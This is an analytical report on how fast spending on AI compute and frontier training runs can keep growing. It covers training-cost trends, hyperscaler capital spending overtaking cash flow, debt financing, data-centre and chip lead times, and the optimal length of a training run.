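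Overestimating growth produced larger errors than underestimating it. Five years after OpenAI's analysis, its fitted trend was about 90 times too high, while the superforecasters' forecast of the 2024 cost was off by a factor of about seven. The superforecasters' error would also grow if spending kept rising quickly, because they forecast so little growth.

These five forecasts amount to perhaps two independent cases. Carey analysed OpenAI's trend, as did Lohn and Musser, and Cotra used it to support her near-term spending forecast. Some tournament forecasters relied on Carey, while others followed Cotra. The outcomes overlap too, because a handful of companies did all the training runs that determined which forecasts were right. The first case is the slowdown after AlphaGo Zero, which made OpenAI's trend too high. The second is the surge in spending after 2022, which made the superforecasters'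 predictions too low and without which Cotra's forecast would have been too high. With so few cases, the recent underestimates are not a good reason to adjust a new forecast upwards.

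## How long can spending on AI compute keep growing?

Spending on AI infrastructure has nearly doubled in 2026, and company plans suggest another large rise in 2027. Spending probably can't keep growing by 70% a year much beyond then. The largest technology companies now invest more cash than their businesses bring in, so further growth depends on lenders, shareholders and the revenue of a few AI developers. The cost of a single training run could grow faster than the industry's total spending for some years, because even the largest runs use only a small part of the world's AI computing power.

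### What a training run costs

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of 41 frontier models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. They started from the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking, and reduced it for the age of the hardware when training began. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips arrive. The cost of a run is then:

amortised cost ≈ value at the start × 0.32 × years of use + energy

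The 0.32 is the yearly loss in natural logarithms. A 90-day run uses up about 8% of the hardware's value.

Training costs grew by an estimated 2.4× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. At public rental rates, the same kind of runs cost about twice as much on average, but costs grew at almost the same rate, 2.5× a year. Leaving out models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost is harder to estimate, raised the growth estimate to about 3× a year.

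Cottier and colleagues extended the trend of 2.4× a year from GPT-4's $40 million and projected that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. That looks about right. The trend reaches roughly $860 million by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Astra's run cost an estimated $1 billion. That estimate is based on Grok 4's cost per FLOP, and would fall to about $670 million if price-performance had improved 1.4× a year between the two models.

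Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of four models. Including experiments raised their estimate of GPT-4's hardware cost to $90 million. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost, depending on the model.

### Why Epoch AI's newer growth rate is higher

Epoch AI's dashboard lists growth in training costs as 3.5× a year, while its table of model costs still lists 2.4×. Epoch doesn't show how it calculated the higher figure, but it may have divided its 5× growth in compute by its 1.49× growth in price-performance, which gives about 3.4×. The compute trend covers only leading language models since 2020, whose training compute has grown faster than that of the mix of language, image and game-playing models that Cottier and colleagues studied from 2016.

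If Epoch derived the 3.5× figure this way, it isn't independent evidence about spending, and the estimate that spending supplies 78% of compute growth is largely circular.

The growth rate appears lower when estimated from individual models. Training cost grew about 3× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and between 2.2× and 2.5× a year from GPT-4 to Astra. If it had grown 3.5× a year since GPT-4, the largest training run of September 2026 would have cost over $3 billion. For recent years, 2.4× a year is the better estimate.

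### One run, one developer and the whole industry

Three quite different amounts can be called "AI spending". The figure for hyperscaler capex comes from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, and the figure for OpenAI's bill comes from testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, which Epoch AI cites.

| Measure | Recent level | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost of the largest run | $0.5 billion (Grok 4, 2025) | 2.4× to 3.5× |
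| OpenAI's compute bill | $50 billion (2026) | about 3× |
| Hyperscaler capex | $777 billion (2026) | about 1.7× |

A developer's compute bill covers training, experiments and serving customers. It can grow faster than the industry's capex as long as the developer keeps taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. In its illustration, two companies that start at 20% and expand their compute a third faster than the world does would use about 80% within five years. To keep quadrupling their compute each year after that, they would need the whole industry to more than double its capex annually, even with better chips.

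A developer that rents computing power pays over several years, but the owner has to buy the chips at the start. When compute bills grow rapidly, owners therefore need a lot of capital before they receive the rent.

### Capital spending has overtaken cash flow

For years, the largest technology companies could pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses generated. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated when this would stop. It fitted exponential trends to quarterly figures from the filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, covering the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure had grown about 70% a year, and operating cash flow, the cash from running the business before investment, about 23%. On these trends, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Changing the start date of the cash flow trend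 gave dates from the second to the fourth quarter.

Capex overtook cash flow when projected. In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex and generated $542.9 billion in cash flow, according to the Reuters analysis *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026). This was the first time capex had exceeded cash flow in data going back to 2011. Both grew faster than Epoch's trends, with cash flow up 29% and capex roughly doubling.

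Alphabet and Meta reached that point earlier than Epoch had projected. The table gives third-quarter free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

| Company | Epoch AI's projected crossover | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | around mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
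| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

A single quarter's figures can be misleading. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up stocks of its own chips for sale. Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than planned, partly because other companies delivered computing facilities late. Amazon's free cash flow has also been negative before. It was −$23.5 billion for the 12 months to June 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow*, and later became positive.

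The companies covered much of the gap by cutting share buybacks 83%, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion. Even so, after dividends and buybacks they were about $65 billion short over the nine months, whereas a year earlier they had $28 billion left over. Once a company stops buying back shares, it has no buybacks left to cut, and Alphabet and Meta have already stopped completely.

Some of the extra spending also pays for higher prices rather than more capacity. Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to about $220 billion, mostly because memory had become more expensive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Morgan Stanley's favorite AI stock is 92% exposed*).

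### Borrowing, leases and guarantees

The hyperscalers have plenty of room to borrow. By mid-October 2026, they had sold about $255 billion of unsecured bonds that year, according to Lichtenberg's account of a Morgan Stanley report. The bank had earlier expected only about $200 billion of additional technology bonds through 2028, with private lenders supplying much more. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Microsoft priced $25 billion of bonds in late October, its first dollar bond sale since 2017. Alphabet has also sold shares, raising $85 billion in one round, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

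Morgan Stanley tested how much more debt the companies could carry. In the test, the ratio of combined earnings to interest payments for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fell from about 31 to 12, which is still comfortable. For Oracle and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, the ratio fell from 4 to 1.8. A rise in interest rates or a disappointing year would affect those two much sooner.

Leases add obligations that capex figures don't include. Hyperscalers have disclosed more than $1.1 trillion of commitments for leases that haven't started yet. Morgan Stanley expects about $195 billion of 2027 spending to take the form of leases.

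AI developers have less cash and shorter records than the hyperscalers, so their suppliers often guarantee their debts. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's computing plans. The largest piece is $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips:

1. Investors lend to a company set up only for this deal.
2. That company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
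3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the chips if the payments stop.
4. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, covers most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and is repaid last. It pays 8.5% interest, while the largest guaranteed part pays 5.75%. Google similarly supports about $15 billion of loans for five data centre sites.

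Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Lenders committed much of the money when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion, before it surged. Broadcom and the lenders hope to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the price of the first deal, the computing systems for this could cost as much as $700 billion. Forkast counted $71 billion of lending to Anthropic within two months.

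The evidence is weaker for lending on that larger scale. Only 13% of the TPU debt exposed investors to Anthropic's credit risk without a guarantee, so the deal mostly shows that they trust Broadcom. A slump in AI demand would also hurt Broadcom's sales just when Broadcom had to pay on its guarantees.

The Bank of England also warned in late November 2026 that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said this makes stress in one area more likely to spread.

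Shareholders had become more cautious by then. *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (Financial Express, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, was down more than 5.8% for October. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reported that Meta's shares fell 7% the day after its results, although the company still held over $82 billion in cash and securities. Technology shares fell sharply again after the US midterm elections in November.

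Falling share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, but the largest companies haven't yet cut their spending plans in response. Meta raised the low end of its 2026 spending range, and Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027 than in 2026.

### Can AI revenue pay for it?

Operating cash flow includes cash from advertising, online retail and office software, so its growth understates how fast AI-related business is expanding. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. Together they took in about $110 billion, up 56% in a year. As cloud computing becomes a larger part of these companies, their total cash flow should grow faster if margins don't fall. Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

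Microsoft also has $677 billion of contracted revenue it has not yet recorded, 73% more than a year earlier. Orders like these depend partly on AI developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. A developer's spending commitment is therefore also counted in a cloud company's orders, and both totals shrink if the developer can't pay.

In its securities filing of 2 November, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Even if spread equally over ten years, they would come to about $90 billion a year, more than the company's annualised revenue of $68 billion.

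Anthropic can meet its commitments if it keeps growing quickly. Its revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, a rate that would more than quadruple revenue in a year. But growth had been 144% the quarter before, and a small operating profit turned into a loss of $567 million. Two quarters are weak evidence of where growth will settle, and the commitments put the company at serious financial risk if growth slows much further.

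### What another year of 70% growth requires

Epoch AI estimated worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In the United States, investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The table starts with spending of $1 trillion and increases it by 70% a year. It assumes that world output is $110 trillion and grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. The last column subtracts the operating cash flow of the five large companies, which is about $0.72 trillion in 2026 and grows 25% a year. It generously assumes that they spend all of it on AI.

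| Year | AI capex | Increase on the year before | Share of world output | Left to finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | — | 0.9% | $0.3 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion | 1.5% | $0.8 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.9 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 2.4% | $1.8 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.9 trillion | $2.0 trillion | 3.9% | $3.5 trillion |
| 2030 | $8.4 trillion | $3.4 trillion | 6.2% | $6.6 trillion |

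AI spending becomes hard to finance before its share of world output becomes a problem. An economy could devote 2.4% of its output to a technology that paid well, but the amount left to raise grows much faster than capex itself. In 2028, that amount would be about seven times the value of the bonds that hyperscalers had sold in 2026 by mid-October.

Revenue would also have to rise to cover the spending. If equipment lasts five years, depreciation on the spending from 2024 to 2028 would be roughly $1.3 trillion in 2028, before counting electricity, staff or profit. The three large cloud businesses now take in about $440 billion a year. At 56% annual growth, their revenue would reach $1.1 trillion by late 2028, still less than the depreciation. This comparison somewhat overstates the shortfall, since buildings last longer than chips and Meta and Google earn much of their return through advertising.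 But it suggests that AI revenue would have to grow faster than it does now.

By 2030, AI capex's share of world output also becomes a serious obstacle. The world invests about a quarter of its output in everything from housing to factories, so AI would account for about a quarter of all investment. Faster economic growth would help only a little at first. If AI doubled the growth of world output to 10% a year, AI capex would still be 5.2% of output in 2030.

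### When growth is likely to slow

Morgan Stanley expects capex by hyperscalers and smaller AI cloud companies to grow 93% in 2026, 61% in 2027 and only 14% in 2028, according to The Tribune's *AI spending growth seen slowing sharply by 2028, marking shift towards software*. Lichtenberg gives the dollar amounts, which include leases. Figures on Morgan Stanley's E*TRADE site cover only the five largest US technology companies, and Vanguard's chart shows the analyst consensus.

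| Spending in trillions of dollars | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, hyperscalers and AI clouds | 0.98 | 1.58 | 1.8 | — | — |
| Morgan Stanley, five largest companies | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | — | — |
| Analyst consensus, hyperscalers | 0.78 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 70% growth from $1 trillion | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 8.4 |

All three forecasts have a large rise in 2027 and a sharp slowdown in 2028. The credit rating agency S&P expects something similar. 王 reports that S&P forecasts negative free cash flow for six large companies in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery by 2029, which requires capex to grow more slowly than cash flow for a while.

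However, the flat consensus forecast after 2027 is weak evidence that spending will stop growing. Analysts have a poor recent record: their consensus for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Morgan Stanley argues that Wall Street underestimated spending in four earlier computing booms by 38% on average. Forecasts several years ahead also tend to flatten when companies haven't announced plans for those years.

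Morgan Stanley thinks demand for compute will exceed supply for many years, and names electricity as the main constraint on construction. After the November fall in share prices, it kept its forecast of $3.4 trillion in spending by the large cloud companies over 2028 and 2029, according to The Tribune's *Morgan Stanley retains USD 3.4 trillion AI spending forecast*. But it expected lenders to become choosier about new data centres and specialised AI cloud companies.

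The optimists have a strong case for the next year or so. Demand exceeds supply, the strongest companies can still borrow easily, and Morgan Stanley estimates returns of 25% to 50% on the capital invested. But these arguments don't establish that capex can grow 70% a year through 2030. That would require revenue to accelerate further, as well as willing lenders. If revenue doesn't accelerate, capex growth has to fall towards cash flow growth, because companies can borrow to cover a widening gap between capex and cash flow for only a few years.

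A reasonable central assumption is that capex grows 50% in 2027, 35% in 2028 and 25% a year after that. Spending would then reach about $3.2 trillion in 2030, or 2.4% of world output. This is higher than the consensus forecast, which has been too low, but far below the 70% path. If lenders lose confidence, spending could fall instead.

### How much further can the cost of one run rise?

Slower capex growth would not immediately limit the largest training runs. Astra's 100,000 or so Blackwell chips match about 250,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and its computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. The Astra run therefore used roughly 7% to 15% of OpenAI's compute.

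If a single run could take half of a developer's compute by 2030, and the leading developer had doubled its share of the world total, the largest run's share of world compute would be 7 to 14 times what it is now. Under the central capex assumption, and if hardware loses 28% of its value a year, the hardware in use would be worth four to five times as much as in 2026. Multiplying these two increases gives a run that would cost roughly 30 to 60 times as much as Astra's, or growth of 2.3× to 2.8× a year.

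That is close to an upper limit, since developers also need compute to run experiments and serve customers. It allows the 2.4× annual growth that Cottier and colleagues measured only if developers concentrate far more of their computing power on one model. Growth of 3.5× a year would mean a 150-fold increase by 2030, but even if capex grew 70% every year, the same assumptions would allow at most about 3.4× a year.

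## How do construction times and chip supply limit growth?

Even well-funded developers must wait for chips, buildings and electricity, and larger projects usually take longer. These delays will probably slow the growth of developers' total compute before they limit the largest training runs. GPT-6 Astra's training run used only about 1% of the world's AI computing power, for perhaps three or four months, so the largest runs can grow faster than the chip supply for several years.

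### Why larger expansions take longer

In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that growth in developers' compute would soon slow, because investors expand in steps and each step takes longer than the last.

Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for something like a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next one. Investors could in theory pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, but nobody knows what it would earn, and the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre alone needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

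The time each step takes depends on its lead time, which runs from planning a project to using the result. Edelman and Ho estimated lead times for increasing amounts of investment by one developer:

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
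| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Cloud companies rent out about a thousand chips at a few days' notice, enough for a run of about 10^24 FLOP. Tens of thousands of chips take months to arrive, and Meta waited six months for 10,000 Nvidia A100s. For the largest orders, chip factories need equipment that comes largely from the Dutch company ASML and takes 12 to 18 months to deliver. Building a factory takes about three years, and permits can add more time.

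Edelman and Ho summarise the pattern as about one extra year of lead time for each tenfold increase in compute. The table supports this, with lead time rising by about 4.5 years over the four tenfold increases from $30 million to $300 billion. But almost half of that rise comes from the new factory, and up to $30 billion, each tenfold increase adds closer to eight or ten months. In their discussion of uncertainty, they also mention eight months and consider four months plausible.

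The factory rows apply less well to a single developer than the other rows do. Chipmakers decide whether to build factories based on demand from all their customers, and worldwide AI spending is already close to $1 trillion a year. A developer that outbid other buyers could therefore invest $300 billion without waiting for a new factory, while a small developer could face a shortage caused by other buyers' demand.

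### Does the rule delay a trillion-dollar cluster to 2035?

Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2× a year. On that trend, they expected a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

The first date can be reproduced from the growth rate. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, which takes 5.3 years at 2.2× a year. Starting in mid-2025, that leads to late 2030.

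The second date is harder to estimate because the delays could add up in two ways. If each tenfold increase adds a year, the delay is 1.8 years. But Edelman and Ho describe the delays as accumulating, which could mean that the first tenfold increase takes one year longer than the trend implies and the next takes two years longer. In that case, the delay is 1 + 0.82 × 2, or 2.6 years.

| How the delay builds up | One year per tenfold | Eight months per tenfold |
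|---|---|---|
| Every tenfold increase adds the same delay | mid-2032 | early 2032 |
| Each tenfold increase adds more than the last | mid-2033 | mid-2032 |
| The whole lead time since $30 million is added | 2035 | late 2033 |

Only the last row reaches 2035, because it adds the full 4.5-year lead time of a trillion-dollar cluster to the 2030 date. But by the same rule, OpenAI's existing $15 billion of compute had a lead time of 2.7 years, which the trend already reflects. If we start from OpenAI's 2025 compute, the rule supports a delay of two or three years instead of five.

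A delay of two or three years would reduce growth in the value of OpenAI's compute from 2.2× a year to about 1.7× or 1.8×. A delay to 2035 would reduce it to under 1.6×.

### Do developers wait for each step to pay off?

Long lead times don't slow growth by themselves. If a company doubles its orders every year and every order takes three years, its deliveries also double every year, with a three-year delay. Growth slows if lead times keep lengthening, or if the company waits for one expansion to earn money before it orders the next. If it always waits, a tenfold expansion every two years gives growth of 3.2× a year, while one every four years gives 1.8×.

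Edelman and Ho discuss several ways around the problem. Better benchmarks might let investors predict returns before a product is on sale. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, or pay more to build faster. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and a determined government could build even faster. Robots might eventually help too. Edelman and Ho expect these measures to reduce the slowdown but not prevent it, although they note there is little evidence on how much time extra spending saves.

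OpenAI's descriptions of its own planning support the idea that growth comes in steps. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote that OpenAI commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals". In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), she wrote that technical and commercial milestones help determine when projects advance.

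But the steps overlap considerably. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, measured by the electricity it can draw. By April 2026 it had secured more than 10 gigawatts in the United States, a goal it had set for 2029, according to *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026). In August it leased another 10-gigawatt campus, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI contracted for five times its existing capacity, so it was not waiting for each expansion to prove itself before committing to the next.

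Some contracted data centres may never be built, because developers can still back out of some projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI paused a project in Britain because of energy costs and dropped one in Norway. The final decision on each site may therefore depend on demand, even when planning starts years earlier. That would make the slowdown milder than strict waiting implies.

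### OpenAI's growth has not slowed yet

Edelman and Ho got their 2.2× growth rate from OpenAI's compute spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Growth has since been faster, at about 3× a year for OpenAI and 4× for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Over a longer period, growth in OpenAI's computing spending is closer to Edelman and Ho's rate. Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI spent about $30 million on computing in 2017, according to The Standard's *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026). Reaching the $50 billion expected for 2026 means average growth of 2.3× a year. Part of the 2026 increase paid for higher rental prices rather than more chips.

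OpenAI's plans imply slower growth. The 2027 figure below is an example that Josh You of Epoch AI used for an internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts. The 2030 figure comes from a company memo described in Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*. The growth rate assumes that OpenAI meets this target at the end of 2030.

| End of year | OpenAI's capacity | Growth per year since previous row |
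|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | — |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 3× |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 3.2× |
| 2027 (forecast) | about 12 GW | 2.5× |
| 2030 (plan) | 30 GW | 1.4× |

Computing power grows faster than electrical capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold from 2023 to 2025, while its electrical capacity rose 9.5-fold.

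The planned slowdown is weak evidence for the lead-time argument, because companies have often not yet made commitments for distant years, and OpenAI has already revised its plans upward. In February 2026 it told investors it would spend around $600 billion on compute through 2030. A July presentation put the figure at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*), though this may include more kinds of infrastructure. Starting from $50 billion in 2026, spending would have to grow about 1.45× a year to reach the first total and about 1.65× a year to reach the second.

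It is also too early to properly test the effect Edelman and Ho describe. Most of the large sites that opened in 2026 were under way before they wrote about it, so it would appear mainly from 2027 onward.

### Electricity lead times and ways around them

Some lead times are now longer than those in Edelman and Ho's table. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven. Lead times for combined-cycle gas turbines, the efficient kind that most gas power stations use, also reached seven years. Turbine manufacturers lost money after a gas boom in the early 2000s and don't plan to expand much.

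Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, avoided both waits. It applied for a permit for its own 360-megawatt power plant, and the permit came six days later. It then ordered 29 smaller turbines derived from jet engines.

Developers can also open a site in phases, which lets them use it and earn from it long before it is complete. Epoch AI tracks the largest data centres with satellite images, permits and company statements. It estimates that Abilene had the computing power of 130,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2025 and 510,000 in May 2026, and projects about a million for November.

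The wait for Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana may also be shorter. Edelman and Ho expected it in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after planning. Epoch now projects that it will reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, though it considers delays more likely than early completion. Tangermann cites reports that developers have delayed or cancelled roughly half the data centres due to open in the United States.

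### Chip sales and the installed stock

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, when developers rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You published this estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026. Epoch AI also found signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The company had begun shipping Rubin chips but had recorded no sales of them by the end of its July quarter.

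Chip sales can also jump from one quarter to the next. The total computing power of the Google TPU chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That was more than all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Steady growth of 2.5× a year would be only about 26% a quarter.

The installed stock is the total of past sales, minus chips that companies have retired or not yet switched on. After a surge in sales, the stock grows faster than sales for a while. Suppose sales are 1 unit in 2022 and 6 in 2023, then grow 2.5× a year. Without chips sold before 2022, the total rises from 7 units in 2023 to 22 in 2024 (3.1×), 59.5 in 2025 (2.7×) and 153 in 2026 (2.6×), gradually approaching the growth rate of sales.

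This helps explain why Epoch AI's figures for total capacity are higher. Epoch earlier found that total capacity had grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. By November 2026, it estimated that capacity had grown 2.6× over the latest year.

The stock of chips also keeps growing after sales level off. When sales have been growing 2.5× a year for some time, the latest year's chips make up 60% of the stock. If sales then stayed flat, the stock would still grow 60% the next year and about 38% the year after, as long as companies retired few chips.

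Installation delays the use of new chips. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to go into use, about 16 million were running by then, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million were. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but it had cut this to weeks by late 2025. A constant delay makes the running stock smaller without changing its growth rate. If more chips had to wait for sites to get power, the running stock would grow more slowly than sales.

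### How long can OpenAI and Anthropic outgrow the industry?

OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the chip supply only by raising their share of the world's compute, which was 15–20% at the end of 2025. In You's example, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's stock triples. Their combined share is:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

The table also shows the result if the world's stock grows 2.6× a year, the latest figure.

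| Years | World stock grows 3× a year | World stock grows 2.6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 31% |
| 2 | 36% | 47% |
| 3 | 47% | 73% |
| 4 | 63% | over 100% |
| 5 | 84% | — |

The companies run out of headroom after 5.6 years in You's example and 3.7 years with the lower figure. Starting from 15% instead of 20% adds exactly one year in the first case and about eight months in the second. If the stock grows 2.25× a year, as Dean forecasts, they would run out in less than three years.

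In practice, growth would have to slow sooner, because OpenAI and Anthropic cannot take every chip. Google, Meta and SpaceX are expanding their own AI developers, and recommender systems, image generators and smaller language models also need compute. Epoch's median estimates for the five leading developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the 16 million then running. If the compute of all five grew a third faster than the world's, they would be using all of it in a little over three years. If OpenAI and Anthropic can together take no more than half of the world's compute, they would reach that limit in two to three years.

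After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. For it to keep quadrupling each year, chip sales would have to quadruple too. If chips keep becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, which is You's figure for the historical rate, capital spending would have to roughly triple annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to $9 trillion in 2029. You considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

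The headroom argument is more robust than the lead-time argument because it depends on arithmetic, not on how investors behave, but its timing is less certain. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry for only a few years, and You warns that this is too little data to establish a stable trend. As long as they keep outgrowing the industry, the headroom shrinks, and the faster they grow, the sooner it runs out.

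### Why training runs are unlikely to get much longer

According to Epoch AI, training time has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020 for language models that were among the five largest when released (90% confidence interval 1.3× to 1.5×). Epoch estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that the trend will reach this limit around May 2027.

The reason is that technology improves while a run is under way. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a certain date. A longer run gets more work out of each chip, but it has to start earlier, with older chips and less efficient algorithms. If *L* is the length of the run in years, and chips and algorithms together improve at a rate *g* in natural logarithms, the useful result is proportional to:

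*L* × e^(−*gL*)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and chip price-performance 1.35×, so *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40. The best length is 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

| Length of run | Useful result, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 4 months | 80% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

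The nine-month limit is therefore soft. A year-long run uses more FLOP and is only about 6% worse than the best run, but a developer would gain nothing by exceeding nine months.

Algorithmic progress is the main reason very long training runs aren't worthwhile. If only chips improved, the longest worthwhile run would last more than three years. Algorithmic progress is hard to measure, and Epoch's estimates range from 2× to 6× a year, which helps explain why its interval for the longest worthwhile run is 6 to 14 months. The date when runs reach that limit is even less certain, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

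The calculation also assumes that a developer cannot adopt better algorithms during a run. A developer that can do so has less reason to keep runs short. Epoch leaves budget growth out of the calculation because it believes developers can add new chips partway through a run. Including budget growth would make the best run shorter.

If training runs stopped getting 1.4× longer each year and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× a year to 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6×. Over three years, compute would rise 46-fold instead of 125-fold. Developers could make up the difference by multiplying the annual growth factor for chips per run by 1.4, either by building clusters more quickly or by spreading a run over several sites.

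The largest training run may be further from the limit on run length than the trend suggests. If Astra took 90 to 120 days, as Infobae reported, later runs could lengthen by a factor of 1.4 each year and not reach the 8.6-month limit until 2029.

### How a single run can outgrow the supply

Sales, the installed stock, the largest data centre and the largest run can all grow at different rates because each is a changing share of something larger. The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year. Epoch fitted this trend to only ten observations. When it varied their sizes and dates to allow for errors, the estimates ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year.

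The largest site can grow faster than the world's stock of chips because it holds only a small share of that stock. A company can concentrate more chips in one place without the industry producing any more of them. In March 2026 the largest site, Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic, had about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or 3–4% of the chips sold by the end of 2025.

The size of the largest site also grows unevenly. In June 2026 Epoch projected that SpaceX's Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and that no site would be much larger until the second half of 2027. Two sites of about 3.5 million, Hyperion and one in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would then follow within months. Hyperion's projected 3.7 million would still be somewhat below the trend, which reaches about 5 million by then.

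For training runs, growth depends on three things:

growth of largest run = growth of world stock × growth of the run's share × growth in run length

With the world's stock of AI chips growing 2.6× a year and training runs lengthening 1.4× a year, the largest run's share of those chips has to grow about 1.4× a year for training compute to grow 5× a year. If runs stop lengthening, the share has to grow 1.9× a year. Astra used about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1% of the roughly 26 million running in mid-2026. That total assumes that the 16 million running at the end of 2025 grew at 2.6× a year. Growing 1.9× a year, the largest run's share would reach 10% in three and a half years, around early 2030.

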